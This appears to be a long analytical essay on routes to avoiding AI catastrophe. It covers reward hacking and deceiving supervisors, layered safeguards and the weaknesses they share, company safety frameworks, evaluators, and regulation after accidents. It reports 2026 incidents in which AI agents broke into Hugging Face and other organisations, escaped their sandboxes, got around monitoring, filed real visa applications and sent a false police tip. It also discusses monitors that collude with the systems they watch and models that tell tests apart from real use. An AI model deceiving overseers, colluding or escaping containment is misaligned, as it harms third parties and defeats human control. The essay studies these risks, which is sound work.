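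The danger of training depends partly on how accurate the reward is. The more a system can gain by deceiving, manipulating or overpowering its supervisors, the more dangerous the training. Karnofsky points out that companies have commercial reasons to make feedback accurate, for instance by splitting tasks into parts that people can check or by having AIs supervise each other. The danger also depends on whether people approve each step of a long task or reward only the result. If they see only the result, they may unknowingly reward manipulation along the way. But rewarding results seems more powerful, and Karnofsky accepts that developers may well prefer it.

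He also considers it unsettled whether a capable system must form ambitious goals and pursue them as far as possible. He says only that the methods of 2023 were not clearly set up to produce such systems.

The remaining factor is which lesson the system learns more easily. A system trained on so much human text may have both the concept "do what the supervisor is hoping for" and the concept "fool the supervisor into thinking I did well". Karnofsky thinks that even a basic audit could make fooling people hard enough for training to disfavour it. A little reinforcement learning might then be enough to teach the system the intended lesson.

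A commenter who had published a paper on this question thought that something was missing. A sufficiently advanced agent would have to test several hypotheses about what earns reward, or it would fail at some tasks. Even if it considered the intended hypothesis much more plausible, it might try seizing the reward signal just in case. In symbols, the test is worthwhile when

p × G > c

where p is the probability the agent gives to the unintended hypothesis, G is what it would gain if that hypothesis were true, and c is the cost of the test. With invented values of 5% for p, 100 for G and 1 for c, the expected gain is five times the cost. An agent that plans far ahead has a large G, so a small p doesn't offer much protection. The commenter expected exceptions in cases such as a game of chess, where the intended hypothesis might be so much simpler that the alternative isn't worth a try.

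Audits raise c, but perhaps not by enough. In an earlier story, Karnofsky suggested that even a slightly higher chance of catching deception could make it much less rewarding. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a reply to that story by two forum members, disputes this. It argues that supervisors would also have to distinguish easily caught deception from the kind that is hard to catch, and almost never penalise honest behaviour. Otherwise the system could learn which kinds of deception go unpunished.

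"Success without dignity" describes several countermeasures that would need luck but no new insight. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to make the best possible case that other AIs are dangerous, while people examine a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could train systems on simulated versions of situations that they cannot create. They could also train a system on its own internal states, for example by penalizing dishonesty, although this might teach it to disguise those states. Karnofsky hopes that a system of roughly human ability would find this too difficult.

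The two forum members were more doubtful about watchdogs, because debates between people do not reliably favour the truth. They were also unsure how much random checks would add, and cited a very simple simulated organism that evolved to get around randomised tests. That took a great many organisms, and a company trains only a few models, but a capable AI might need fewer attempts.

In 2023 Karnofsky was somewhat optimistic because companies trained their models with a great deal of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning. He could imagine reaching TAI with this approach and a few additions, such as greater scale, longer memory and a way for a model to delegate tasks to copies of itself. He also guessed that the situation would get worse as developers rewarded outcomes more, and it has. Since late 2024 they have used much more reinforcement learning to produce models that reason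 at length, so one of the conditions that made luck plausible to him is now weaker.

### Knowing human values and caring about them

Some readers thought newer evidence made a lucky outcome look more likely. One LessWrong commenter argued that people on the site had underestimated how easily models learn human values from data and overestimated the need for brilliant insights compared with engineering. The commenter suggested that developers could write large artificial datasets about human values and train a model on them before it was capable of deception.

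Another commenter agreed in part. The basics of human values are fairly simple, and a single textbook could probably teach alien zookeepers how to keep most of their humans alive. The details are much more complicated (the commenter estimated that about half of any general library concerns how to make people happy), but language models are good at learning complicated details. The difficulty is getting a system to care. Models learn from many people's writing, so they pick up ambition and competitiveness along with consideration for others. The commenter cited autocrats as evidence of what humans do with unchecked power. Few autocracies have gone well for their subjects, though this may partly reflect what sort of person becomes an autocrat.

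A system that understands people well is only slightly more likely to be safe by luck. Understanding people removes one way to fail, in which the system wants to help but misjudges what people want. It may also make it easier for the system to learn what its developers intend during training. But it would also help the system fool its supervisors.

*No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, covers the same disagreement. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, says pretraining produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. That assumption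 is close to minimal dignity, and he is far more hopeful than Karnofsky's 10% chance of success requires.

### Other people's systems and stronger systems

Even if one company's systems are safe, what Karnofsky calls the deployment problem remains. People must stop misaligned systems of about human level that others build, and keep AI aligned as it passes that level. His countermeasures become less reliable as systems improve, because people would find it harder to judge arguments between cleverer AIs, and the AIs would get better at noticing when they are in training and at manipulating their own internal states.

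On the other hand, people would have aligned AIs to help with alignment research, collect evidence of danger and monitor other systems. AIs would also speed up capabilities research, but Karnofsky argues that alignment doesn't have to keep pace for long, since one decisive success could be enough. Researchers might find an inexpensive alignment method that also works on much stronger systems. A convincing demonstration of danger might lead governments to establish standards and monitoring. Or AIs might become so good at finding and patching security holes that people could contain even extremely capable systems. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put particular hope in governments, because AI was already a geopolitical priority for the United States and governments rule out few options when pursuing such priorities.

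Any of these developments could make misaligned systems rare compared with aligned ones, and the aligned majority could then use its numbers to keep them rare. This is a much weaker requirement than in Scenario 4, where nobody can deploy an unaligned system at all. Whether it is enough depends on how much damage a small minority can do. Karnofsky notes that people willing to cause mass destruction at their own expense occasionally appear but have not managed it. Even a few surviving humans might be enough to stop heavily outnumbered misaligned AIs. But those would-be destroyers had human abilities and existing weapons. One LessWrong reader thought that nobody could track down a self-replicating space probe launched by a misaligned AI, while another replied that a missile could catch it because the missile would not have to slow down at the end.

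Keeping systems aligned beyond human level is less certain. Optimists describe something like mathematical induction, in which an aligned system helps people align a slightly stronger one, which helps with the next. The result depends heavily on how reliable each step is. With an invented success rate of 95% per generation, all ten of ten generations stay aligned about 60% of the time, and with 99%, about 90% of the time. People could improve these odds by repairing failures, if they noticed them. The researchers Transformer interviewed had not seen the induction tested above human level. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to start breaking down once they are.

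How quickly AI improves after reaching human level also matters. AIs that do research might mainly produce more AIs of human ability, or they might produce much more capable ones. Karnofsky considers the second possibility more dangerous and, tentatively, more likely. He accepts that only months might separate human-level AI from something far beyond it, but hopes that human-level systems could do a lot of work in that time.

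"Success without dignity" lists the three most common arguments that this picture is hopeless:

- AI could become very powerful so quickly that people face the harder alignment problem without first having safe human-level systems to help them.
- Human-level ability may be very hard to achieve without producing ambitious, misaligned aims. Karnofsky had debated this with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and could imagine being about 70% confident in Soares's view after much more thought.
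- Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones greatly outnumber them.

Karnofsky finds each argument plausible but less than 50% likely. Together, they could still make failure likely. If the three were independent, each had a 40% chance of being right, and any one were enough to cause failure, there would be only a 22% chance that all three were wrong. At 49% each, that chance falls to 13%. This is just above the 10% he claims, so his numbers are consistent, but rejecting the arguments one at a time does not justify much optimism.

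### Five developers

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between one lucky company and a lucky world. Suppose that five developers each build a transformative system, and that each system has a 30% chance of being safe. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five are safe is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the systems are either all safe or all unsafe, the chance is 30%.

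| Condition for success | Independent luck | Shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| All five systems are safe | 0.24% | 30% |
| At least three are safe | 16% | 30% |
| At least one is safe | 83% | 30% |

Scenario 4 rules out any unaligned deployment, so without outside help it needs all five. Karnofsky hopes for an aligned majority, which needs roughly three, and probably more, since he wants misaligned systems to be rare.

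If the first powerful system is safe by luck, later systems are likely to share at least some of that luck. Training an advanced system costs far more than running copies of it, so many organisations would license an existing one, and those that built their own would tend to copy a method that had worked. But developers adapt models to different tasks with different data, and someone could retrain a safe model into an unsafe one. Identical systems would also share any hidden flaw. If they were deceptive, they might coordinate easily, and people might get no warning from a single early failure.

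Uncertainty about how hard alignment is makes the developers' outcomes look more correlated. Karnofsky finds it plausible that the initial problem is trivial, and also that it is fiendishly hard. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is easy and each system is safe 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that it is hard and each is safe 10% of the time. Each developer's chance of a safe system still averages 30%, but the chance that all five are safe is now almost 15%, about sixty times what it would be if their luck were independent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that alignment is easy, so this version of the scenario has a lot in common with Scenario 1.

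Alternatively, the first developer could secure the other systems. With a 30% chance that the first system is safe and a 50% chance of then securing the others, this scenario succeeds 15% of the time. Hobbhahn and colleagues rely mainly on persuasion and a low alignment tax. Force is another option, but *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first aligned system probably would not carry out a pivotal act. In a realistically slow takeoff, it could not melt its rivals' chips with tiny robots and would have to use more conventional methods, such as sabotage by hacking. The essay also argues that the first such systems would probably follow orders, because the people in charge like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. Those people would therefore decide whether to attack a competitor. The commenter who had argued for moderate pessimism thought that a fast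 takeoff might be better because it would give somebody great power early, whereas a slow one would leave more actors to coordinate. But a fast takeoff would also leave less time to discover that the first system was not safe.

Developers could also improve their odds by agreeing to deploy only the system that looks safest. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* gives the example of two firms, one with a 10% chance of building an aligned system and the other with a 4% chance. The first firm tests its finished system and, in more than half of all cases, concludes that the chance of alignment is below 4%. It should then prefer to let the other firm try. How often this happens depends on the test. A test that passed every aligned system and caught two thirds of the misaligned ones would reject the first firm's system 60% of the time. If the test were perfect and both firms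 were willing to wait, at least one would succeed 13.6% of the time, compared with 10% for the first firm alone.

Pooling luck gains nothing if the firms' luck is completely shared, because when one firm fails, the other does too. It helps most when their luck is least shared, which is also when their systems are least likely to all be safe. Pooling requires a trustworthy test, which the researchers in Scenario 4 lack, and a firm that will give up its lead if the result is bad. The two forum members expected prestige to make deployment hard to resist, and suggested giving more prestige to developers who hold back a potentially dangerous model.

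## The scenario in which many imperfect safeguards work together

In Scenario 2 of "What success looks like", several international companies build and deploy powerful AI in the ten years after the first TAI. The scenario doesn't require alignment to be easy or luck with the first system. Governments notice how much society is changing and make safety a priority, and well-chosen rules and incentives lead all the companies to do the same. The companies test each model on large alignment benchmarks and monitor it in use. They employ red teams, set alarms, install off switches in software and hardware, and keep contingency plans for many kinds of failure. Regulators use their own AI systems to track and forecast the effects on society.

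In this scenario, individual safeguards sometimes fail. A model might fool several benchmarks before a red team notices the deception, but no model ever gets past all the safeguards. As long as the safeguards multiply and improve faster than individual AI systems get better at fooling them, people avoid losing control of a misaligned AI "indefinitely".

### Five checks

Some invented numbers show why the idea is attractive. Suppose that a dangerous failure has to get past five checks, and that each check misses 10% of failures, independently of the others. The share that gets past all five is

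0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. None of the checks is impressive, but together they are very good.

Now suppose that the five checks share a weakness that makes all of them useless in 1% of cases. The share becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.01

or about 1 in 100, a thousand times as many. Adding more checks with the same weakness hardly helps. Ten independent checks would let through one failure in ten billion, but ten checks with the shared weakness still let through 1 in 100. Reducing the weakness from 1% of cases to 0.1% is worth far more, because it brings the share down to about 1 in 1,000. The weakness is also hard to find by testing the checks one at a time, since each would miss 10.9% of failures instead of 10%. Somebody has to try the same failures on all five.

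Shared weaknesses are likely in practice. Recent models can often tell a test from real use, and a model that can do so may behave well for both the benchmark and the red team. Companies also use AI for many of their checks. In an October 2024 plan that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of protection against misuse, each meant to catch what the earlier ones let through: access controls, filters that screen requests and answers immediately, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the rules. In one possible design for the monitoring, a small Claude model would scan the text and pass anything suspicious to a larger one. This is cheap, and people could not read that much text, but models from one developer probably share some blind spots.

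The same arithmetic applies to the failures that Hobbhahn and colleagues name: safeguards that fall behind, cooperation between AIs, and misuse. If systems improve and the safeguards do not, all five checks get worse together. When each check misses 20% instead of 10%, the share that gets through rises 32-fold, to 1 in 3,125. At 50% it is 1 in 32. Cooperation between AIs removes checks entirely, because a monitor that cooperates with the system it watches no longer checks it, and copies of one model might serve as several of the five checks. Misuse reduces the number of relevant checks. A system that obeys a malicious user is not deceiving its operator, so a test for deception will not find anything wrong. If only two of the five checks deal with misuse and each misses 10%, 1 case in 100 gets through even when they are independent.

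### The yearly risk

How often people lose control depends on both the number of dangerous failures and the share that gets past the checks. With 1,000 dangerous failures a year, five independent checks would leave about a 1% chance each year that one gets through, while five checks with the shared weakness would let through about ten a year.

Even a modest yearly risk adds up. If the chance of losing control is a constant 5% a year, the chance of still being in control after 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. After 50 years it is 8%, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if the risk starts at 5% and halves every year, the chance of never losing control is

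(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.0125) × … ≈ 0.90

Even with good safeguards, people can therefore keep control indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling, and falls quickly enough that all the yearly risks add up to a finite total. A risk of 5% divided by the number of the year (5%, 2.5%, 1.7% and so on) also falls forever, but its total grows without limit, so people would eventually lose control. That would probably take a long time, since the chance of keeping control for a century would be 77%. The difference between these two declining risks is fairly small for anyone alive today.

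This gives a more exact version of the scenario's condition. Suppose AI use spreads so fast that the number of dangerous failures doubles every year. For the yearly risk to halve, the share of failures that gets past the safeguards has to fall to a quarter of its previous value each year. Adding one independent check a year, with a 10% miss rate, would be more than enough. But a weakness common to all the checks keeps that share from falling below some minimum. Once the share reaches that minimum, the risk grows with the number of failures, no matter how many checks people add. Adding and improving safeguards can therefore keep meeting the condition only if people also keep finding and removing the weaknesses they have in common.

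In the comments, one of the post's authors was less confident than the word "indefinitely" suggests, and expected the most realistic outcome to be a mixture of approaches that never feels fully stable, like the situation with nuclear weapons today but worse. Another commenter thought 50 to 100 years of alignment would be enough. That is a much easier target, though a 90% chance of lasting a century still requires an average risk of failure of only about 0.1% a year.

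### Company frameworks

By 2026 many of the scenario's safeguards existed in some form, but companies had mostly introduced them voluntarily. The main documents are frontier safety frameworks, in which a company explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies, found that they included conditions for halting development and deployment, but that the companies expressed only an intention to explore oversight by outsiders or boards.

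The frameworks generally set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. These thresholds resemble the fire alarms in "What success looks like". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

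In August 2026 OpenAI began to rewrite this framework, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and its model Astra had come close to Critical in cybersecurity. Much of the document dated from 2023, and models were now approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite began only after these events, which is evidence that the safeguards had fallen behind. But OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold during the rewrite, and slowing development is another way to let safeguards catch up. The new monitoring, however, adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This overhead is an alignment tax, which a company in a close race would be tempted to avoid.

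Anthropic's policy explicitly takes such competition into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, dropped this unconditional pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

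In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay developing and deploying a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has to match them. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. But neither promise applies to a close race against careless competitors, which is probably the most dangerous case.

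In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. These views are compatible, and neither is encouraging for Scenario 2, in which governments get every company to make safety a priority. Anthropic's reasoning implies that without this, even a company that wants to be careful may not hold back.

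The thresholds have also proved hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but reported that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them but the overall pace stays constant or slows. Anthropic reasons, sensibly, that progress might then continue at the same rate rather than accelerate. Still, a threshold is less useful as a warning if the company can redefine it as its models get closer to it.

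### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's, are the closest equivalent to the auditing firms that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 2026, six METR employees had office space, hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content.

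Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in this tier, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Some redactions are hard to avoid, since the same technical detail can be both commercially valuable and important for judging the danger.

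The conflict of interest that "What success looks like" predicted has appeared too. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. But a large consultancy can survive losing one client, while a small nonprofit may be unable to work without the access that AI companies give it.

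OpenAI has also committed to embedded assessors, but CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it was still finalising contracts in October. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals could weaken both employees' willingness to raise concerns and outside evaluation, because evaluators depend partly on employees to tell them where to look.

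Even independent evaluators with full access could offer only limited assurance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results vary more for groups of agents than for a single model. This makes it harder to test for one of the failures in Scenario 2, cooperation between AIs, which only appears in groups.

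Evaluators also have no power to stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' systems are dangerous anyway. The policy requires a full outside review only if the trust requests one, or if the company has a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and has removed important information from the public report.

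### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers use them to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. "What success looks like" does not include them in its catalogue, but they would suit Scenario 2 well. A list of five safeguards does not show whether they share a weakness. In a good safety case, the developer would have to argue that the safeguards have no shared weakness, and a reviewer could challenge that argument.

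In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Its guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do, and live monitoring that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected run. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

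OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, extends the approach to the whole life of a model. It combines alignment of the model itself, sandboxes that isolate it, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. OpenAI had concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models. The four protections differ more from one another than filters built from related models would, so a single weakness is less likely to disable them all.

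According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepts that this delays releases. It has also built a central control, close to the scenario's off switch, that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds. The control works through the shared computing infrastructure, so each project does not need its own way to shut down. It covers research at one company, whereas the scenario has several companies with systems in use around the world.

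### What is in place, voluntary or missing

"What success looks like" matches ten catalysts to this scenario. Most existed by late 2026, though often in a weaker form than described.

| Catalyst | Late 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams | Companies run their own and work with outside ones | In place, mostly voluntary |
| Auditing firms | Several evaluators work with Anthropic; OpenAI was still arranging contracts in October | Voluntary, without uniform rules |
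| Bounties | Anthropic pays outsiders who find flaws in its safeguards | Voluntary |
| Benchmarks | Many tests, but no reliable way to predict behaviour in the real world | Partly in place |
| Fire alarms | Capability thresholds; automatic alerts in OpenAI's training guidelines | Each company judges its own |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Anthropic accepts anonymous reports about breaches of its policy and promises not to retaliate | Depends partly on company policy |
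| Rules on transparency | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months; some laws require disclosure | Partly compulsory |
| Contingency plans | OpenAI's central stop control | In place at company level; wider plans missing |
| Security clearances | Anthropic limits its unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees | Company policy |
| Norms of safety | Broad agreement among experts on what companies should do | In place, but not binding |

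Some of the voluntary measures have since influenced legislation, and GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how its practices meet the new requirements, and noted that its *Preparedness Framework* includes some practices that go beyond them. The processes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally.

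Experts' agreement predates most of these measures. In June 2023, *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported the views of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 safety practices. On average, 85% agreed that companies should adopt a given practice, and 98% supported risk assessments before deployment, outside audits, red teams and monitoring. The researchers chose the 92 people they invited, and 41 did not respond, so the figures may overstate the consensus. But they suggest that disagreement about what to do was not the main obstacle.

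The scenario includes an authority that can make every company take part, which the world of 2026 largely lacks. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. It adds that developers may otherwise have very different ideas of what counts as a good assessment.

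The experts in the 2023 survey were less enthusiastic about letting researchers from competing companies examine a model before its release. This practice came 48th out of 50, although the experts still favoured it on average. Competitors would bring different tools and habits and have little reason to overlook a flaw, so the practice may deserve a higher rank if the main danger is a weakness that all of a company's checks share.

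## The scenario in which an accident brings regulation

Scenario 2 depends on an authority that can make every company take safety seriously, and in Scenario 3 of "What success looks like", an accident gives governments a reason to create one. By 2040, people use AI for voice assistants, driverless cars and largely automated supply chains, and few of them worry about its safety. Alignment is still difficult, so many companies ignore any problem that doesn't make their products less useful. Then an advanced system at a leading quantitative finance firm, which trades on mathematical models, exploits a loophole on its own. Its trades earn extraordinary wealth and cause an unprecedented stock market crash. The resulting recession eliminates hundreds of millions of jobs and leads to humanitarian crises in developing countries.

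Safety advocates use the public outcry to win strict new rules. Private companies can use AI above a certain capability only under a global framework that requires intensive vetting, possibly with alignment researchers examining each system individually. The rules bar advanced systems from some tasks, such as trading and controlling weapons. AI development slows severely. Alignment research gains time, money and people, and produces much better solutions.

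### From the crash to the solutions

The accident has to be bad enough to alarm governments but not so bad that they can no longer act. It also has to happen before anyone builds a system that could take control, or the extra time for research comes too late. The imagined crash eliminates several times as many jobs as the financial crisis of 2008, which added roughly 30 million people to the world's unemployed.

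The aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis offers some support for the next step. Governments rewrote their banking laws, and by 2010 regulators from the main economies had agreed on common capital standards for banks, known as Basel III. A financial disaster can therefore lead to international rules within a few years. But those rules applied to banks, which had caused the crisis, whereas the rules in Scenario 3 cover every kind of advanced AI after a crisis caused by a trading system.

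A smaller crash led to a much narrower response. On 6 May 2010 automated selling helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9%, and most of the loss disappeared within the hour. Within weeks, American regulators introduced automatic trading halts for individual shares. They treated the event as a problem with markets, and they could treat the crash of 2040 the same way. The system in the story apparently made money, as its owners wanted, but in a way they had not foreseen. A financial regulator might see this as a loophole to close, even though an alignment researcher would recognise it as a familiar kind of failure.

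Safety advocates would therefore have to offer a convincing explanation and a workable proposal while people were still angry. This fits the catalysts that Hobbhahn and colleagues match to the scenario, which include lobbying, auditing firms and benchmarks. These take years to build, and a government in a hurry will use whatever already exists.

The story's last step, from slower development to better research, is weak because it leaves out the effect on funding. A crash on this scale would destroy much of the wealth that pays for alignment research. For example, the main donors of Open Philanthropy owed their fortune to Facebook. Governments might replace the money, but they would also be dealing with a recession, and some would see AI as a way out of it.

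The scenario can be split into six steps: a survivable accident that happens early enough, blame that falls on AI in general, strict rules, worldwide adoption of those rules, slower AI development, and successful research. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance of all six would be about 26%. Partial success, such as strict rules in one large country or an extra year for research, would still be worth having.

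### Nuclear power

Hobbhahn and colleagues say they modelled the scenario on nuclear power, which is heavily regulated and, because of several accidents, less widely used than it might have been. Some countries fit this description well. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany set a date for giving up nuclear power, and it shut its last reactors in 2023.

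The United States fits less well because its nuclear boom had ended before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which led regulators to demand better controls and training. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s but only a handful a year by the middle of the decade. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, interest rates rose, and reactors cost more and took longer to build than their owners had planned. The accident made the industry less likely to recover.

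France reacted differently to the same accidents. It had little coal, oil or gas, and its government had decided in 1974 to build reactors quickly to depend less on imports. It kept building after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and nuclear power still supplies most of its electricity. Accidents seem to slow a technology most when it is already in trouble or the country can manage without it. Neither condition applies to AI in the 2020s, which attracts huge investment and which governments consider vital to their power.

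Nuclear weapons may be a better comparison for a technology that rival states want. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The United States then stopped routinely flying nuclear-armed bombers but kept the weapons.

The nuclear industry also shows that slower progress doesn't always make a technology safer. With few new reactors under construction, old designs stayed in service for decades. Strict vetting of new AI systems could similarly leave people using older, worse ones, unless the rules applied to those too.

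### Anger, patches and narrow rules

A commenter under "What success looks like" agreed that a major accident would be enough to cause broad concern about AI, but doubted that one was necessary, because the public and governments would pay more attention anyway as AI became more obviously powerful. This view still allows for regulation, and getting it without a disaster would be much better. But the commenter added that neither concern nor an accident automatically leads to sensible policy.

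The commenter expected that if one state caused a global catastrophe, the others would be angry with it and fix the particular weakness, but would not slow down themselves. After Chernobyl, states found it much easier to agree to share information than to give anything up. Within five months they had adopted a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. But Western operators could point out that the Soviet reactor had a dangerous design, and most kept running their own reactors.

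The commenter also expected strong regulation after an accident to cover the deployment of AI but not its development. Such rules would slow development indirectly, because companies that cannot sell a system have less money to build the next one. But the rules would do little about the danger that worries Yudkowsky, that a system could escape or deceive its makers before release. Even the rules in Scenario 3 mainly cover use.

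Finally, the rules might apply only to the field in which the accident happened. Governments do not by default respond to an accident in another field by stopping companies from making ever larger language models. The ban on AI trading is the scenario's easiest rule to imagine, and it might be the only one to pass.

### The incidents of 2026

The first widely reported accidents with autonomous AI came fourteen years earlier than in the story, mostly while companies were testing or training their systems. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models in an internal test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, then began reviewing what else its agents had done. By late October it had informed more than 100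 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Other developers had similar problems. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security evaluations. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a stranger case, which Anthropic reported in October. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a government form to fill out. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August, and the department processed none of them. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia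 police a false tip about a homicide.

These incidents were far smaller than the crash in Scenario 3. They caused no recession, and the public learned of many of them only because the companies disclosed them. A weak government response to them is therefore little evidence of what governments would do after a catastrophe, though a strong response would have been good evidence for the scenario.

### Pauses at the companies

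Companies reacted faster than governments. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

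The pause was useful but very different from the slowdown in Scenario 3, which gives researchers enough time to solve alignment. OpenAI used its 11 days to improve containment, and outsiders could not confirm even that improvement. METR and Redwood Research had earlier found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

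Anthropic's delay looks more like the end of the scenario. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued. The delay gives safety work more time and people, as in Scenario 3, but Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. The summer's events may still have influenced him. Six weeks is also a modest delay, and he asked for binding laws because voluntary measures would not reach every company.

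### The response in Washington

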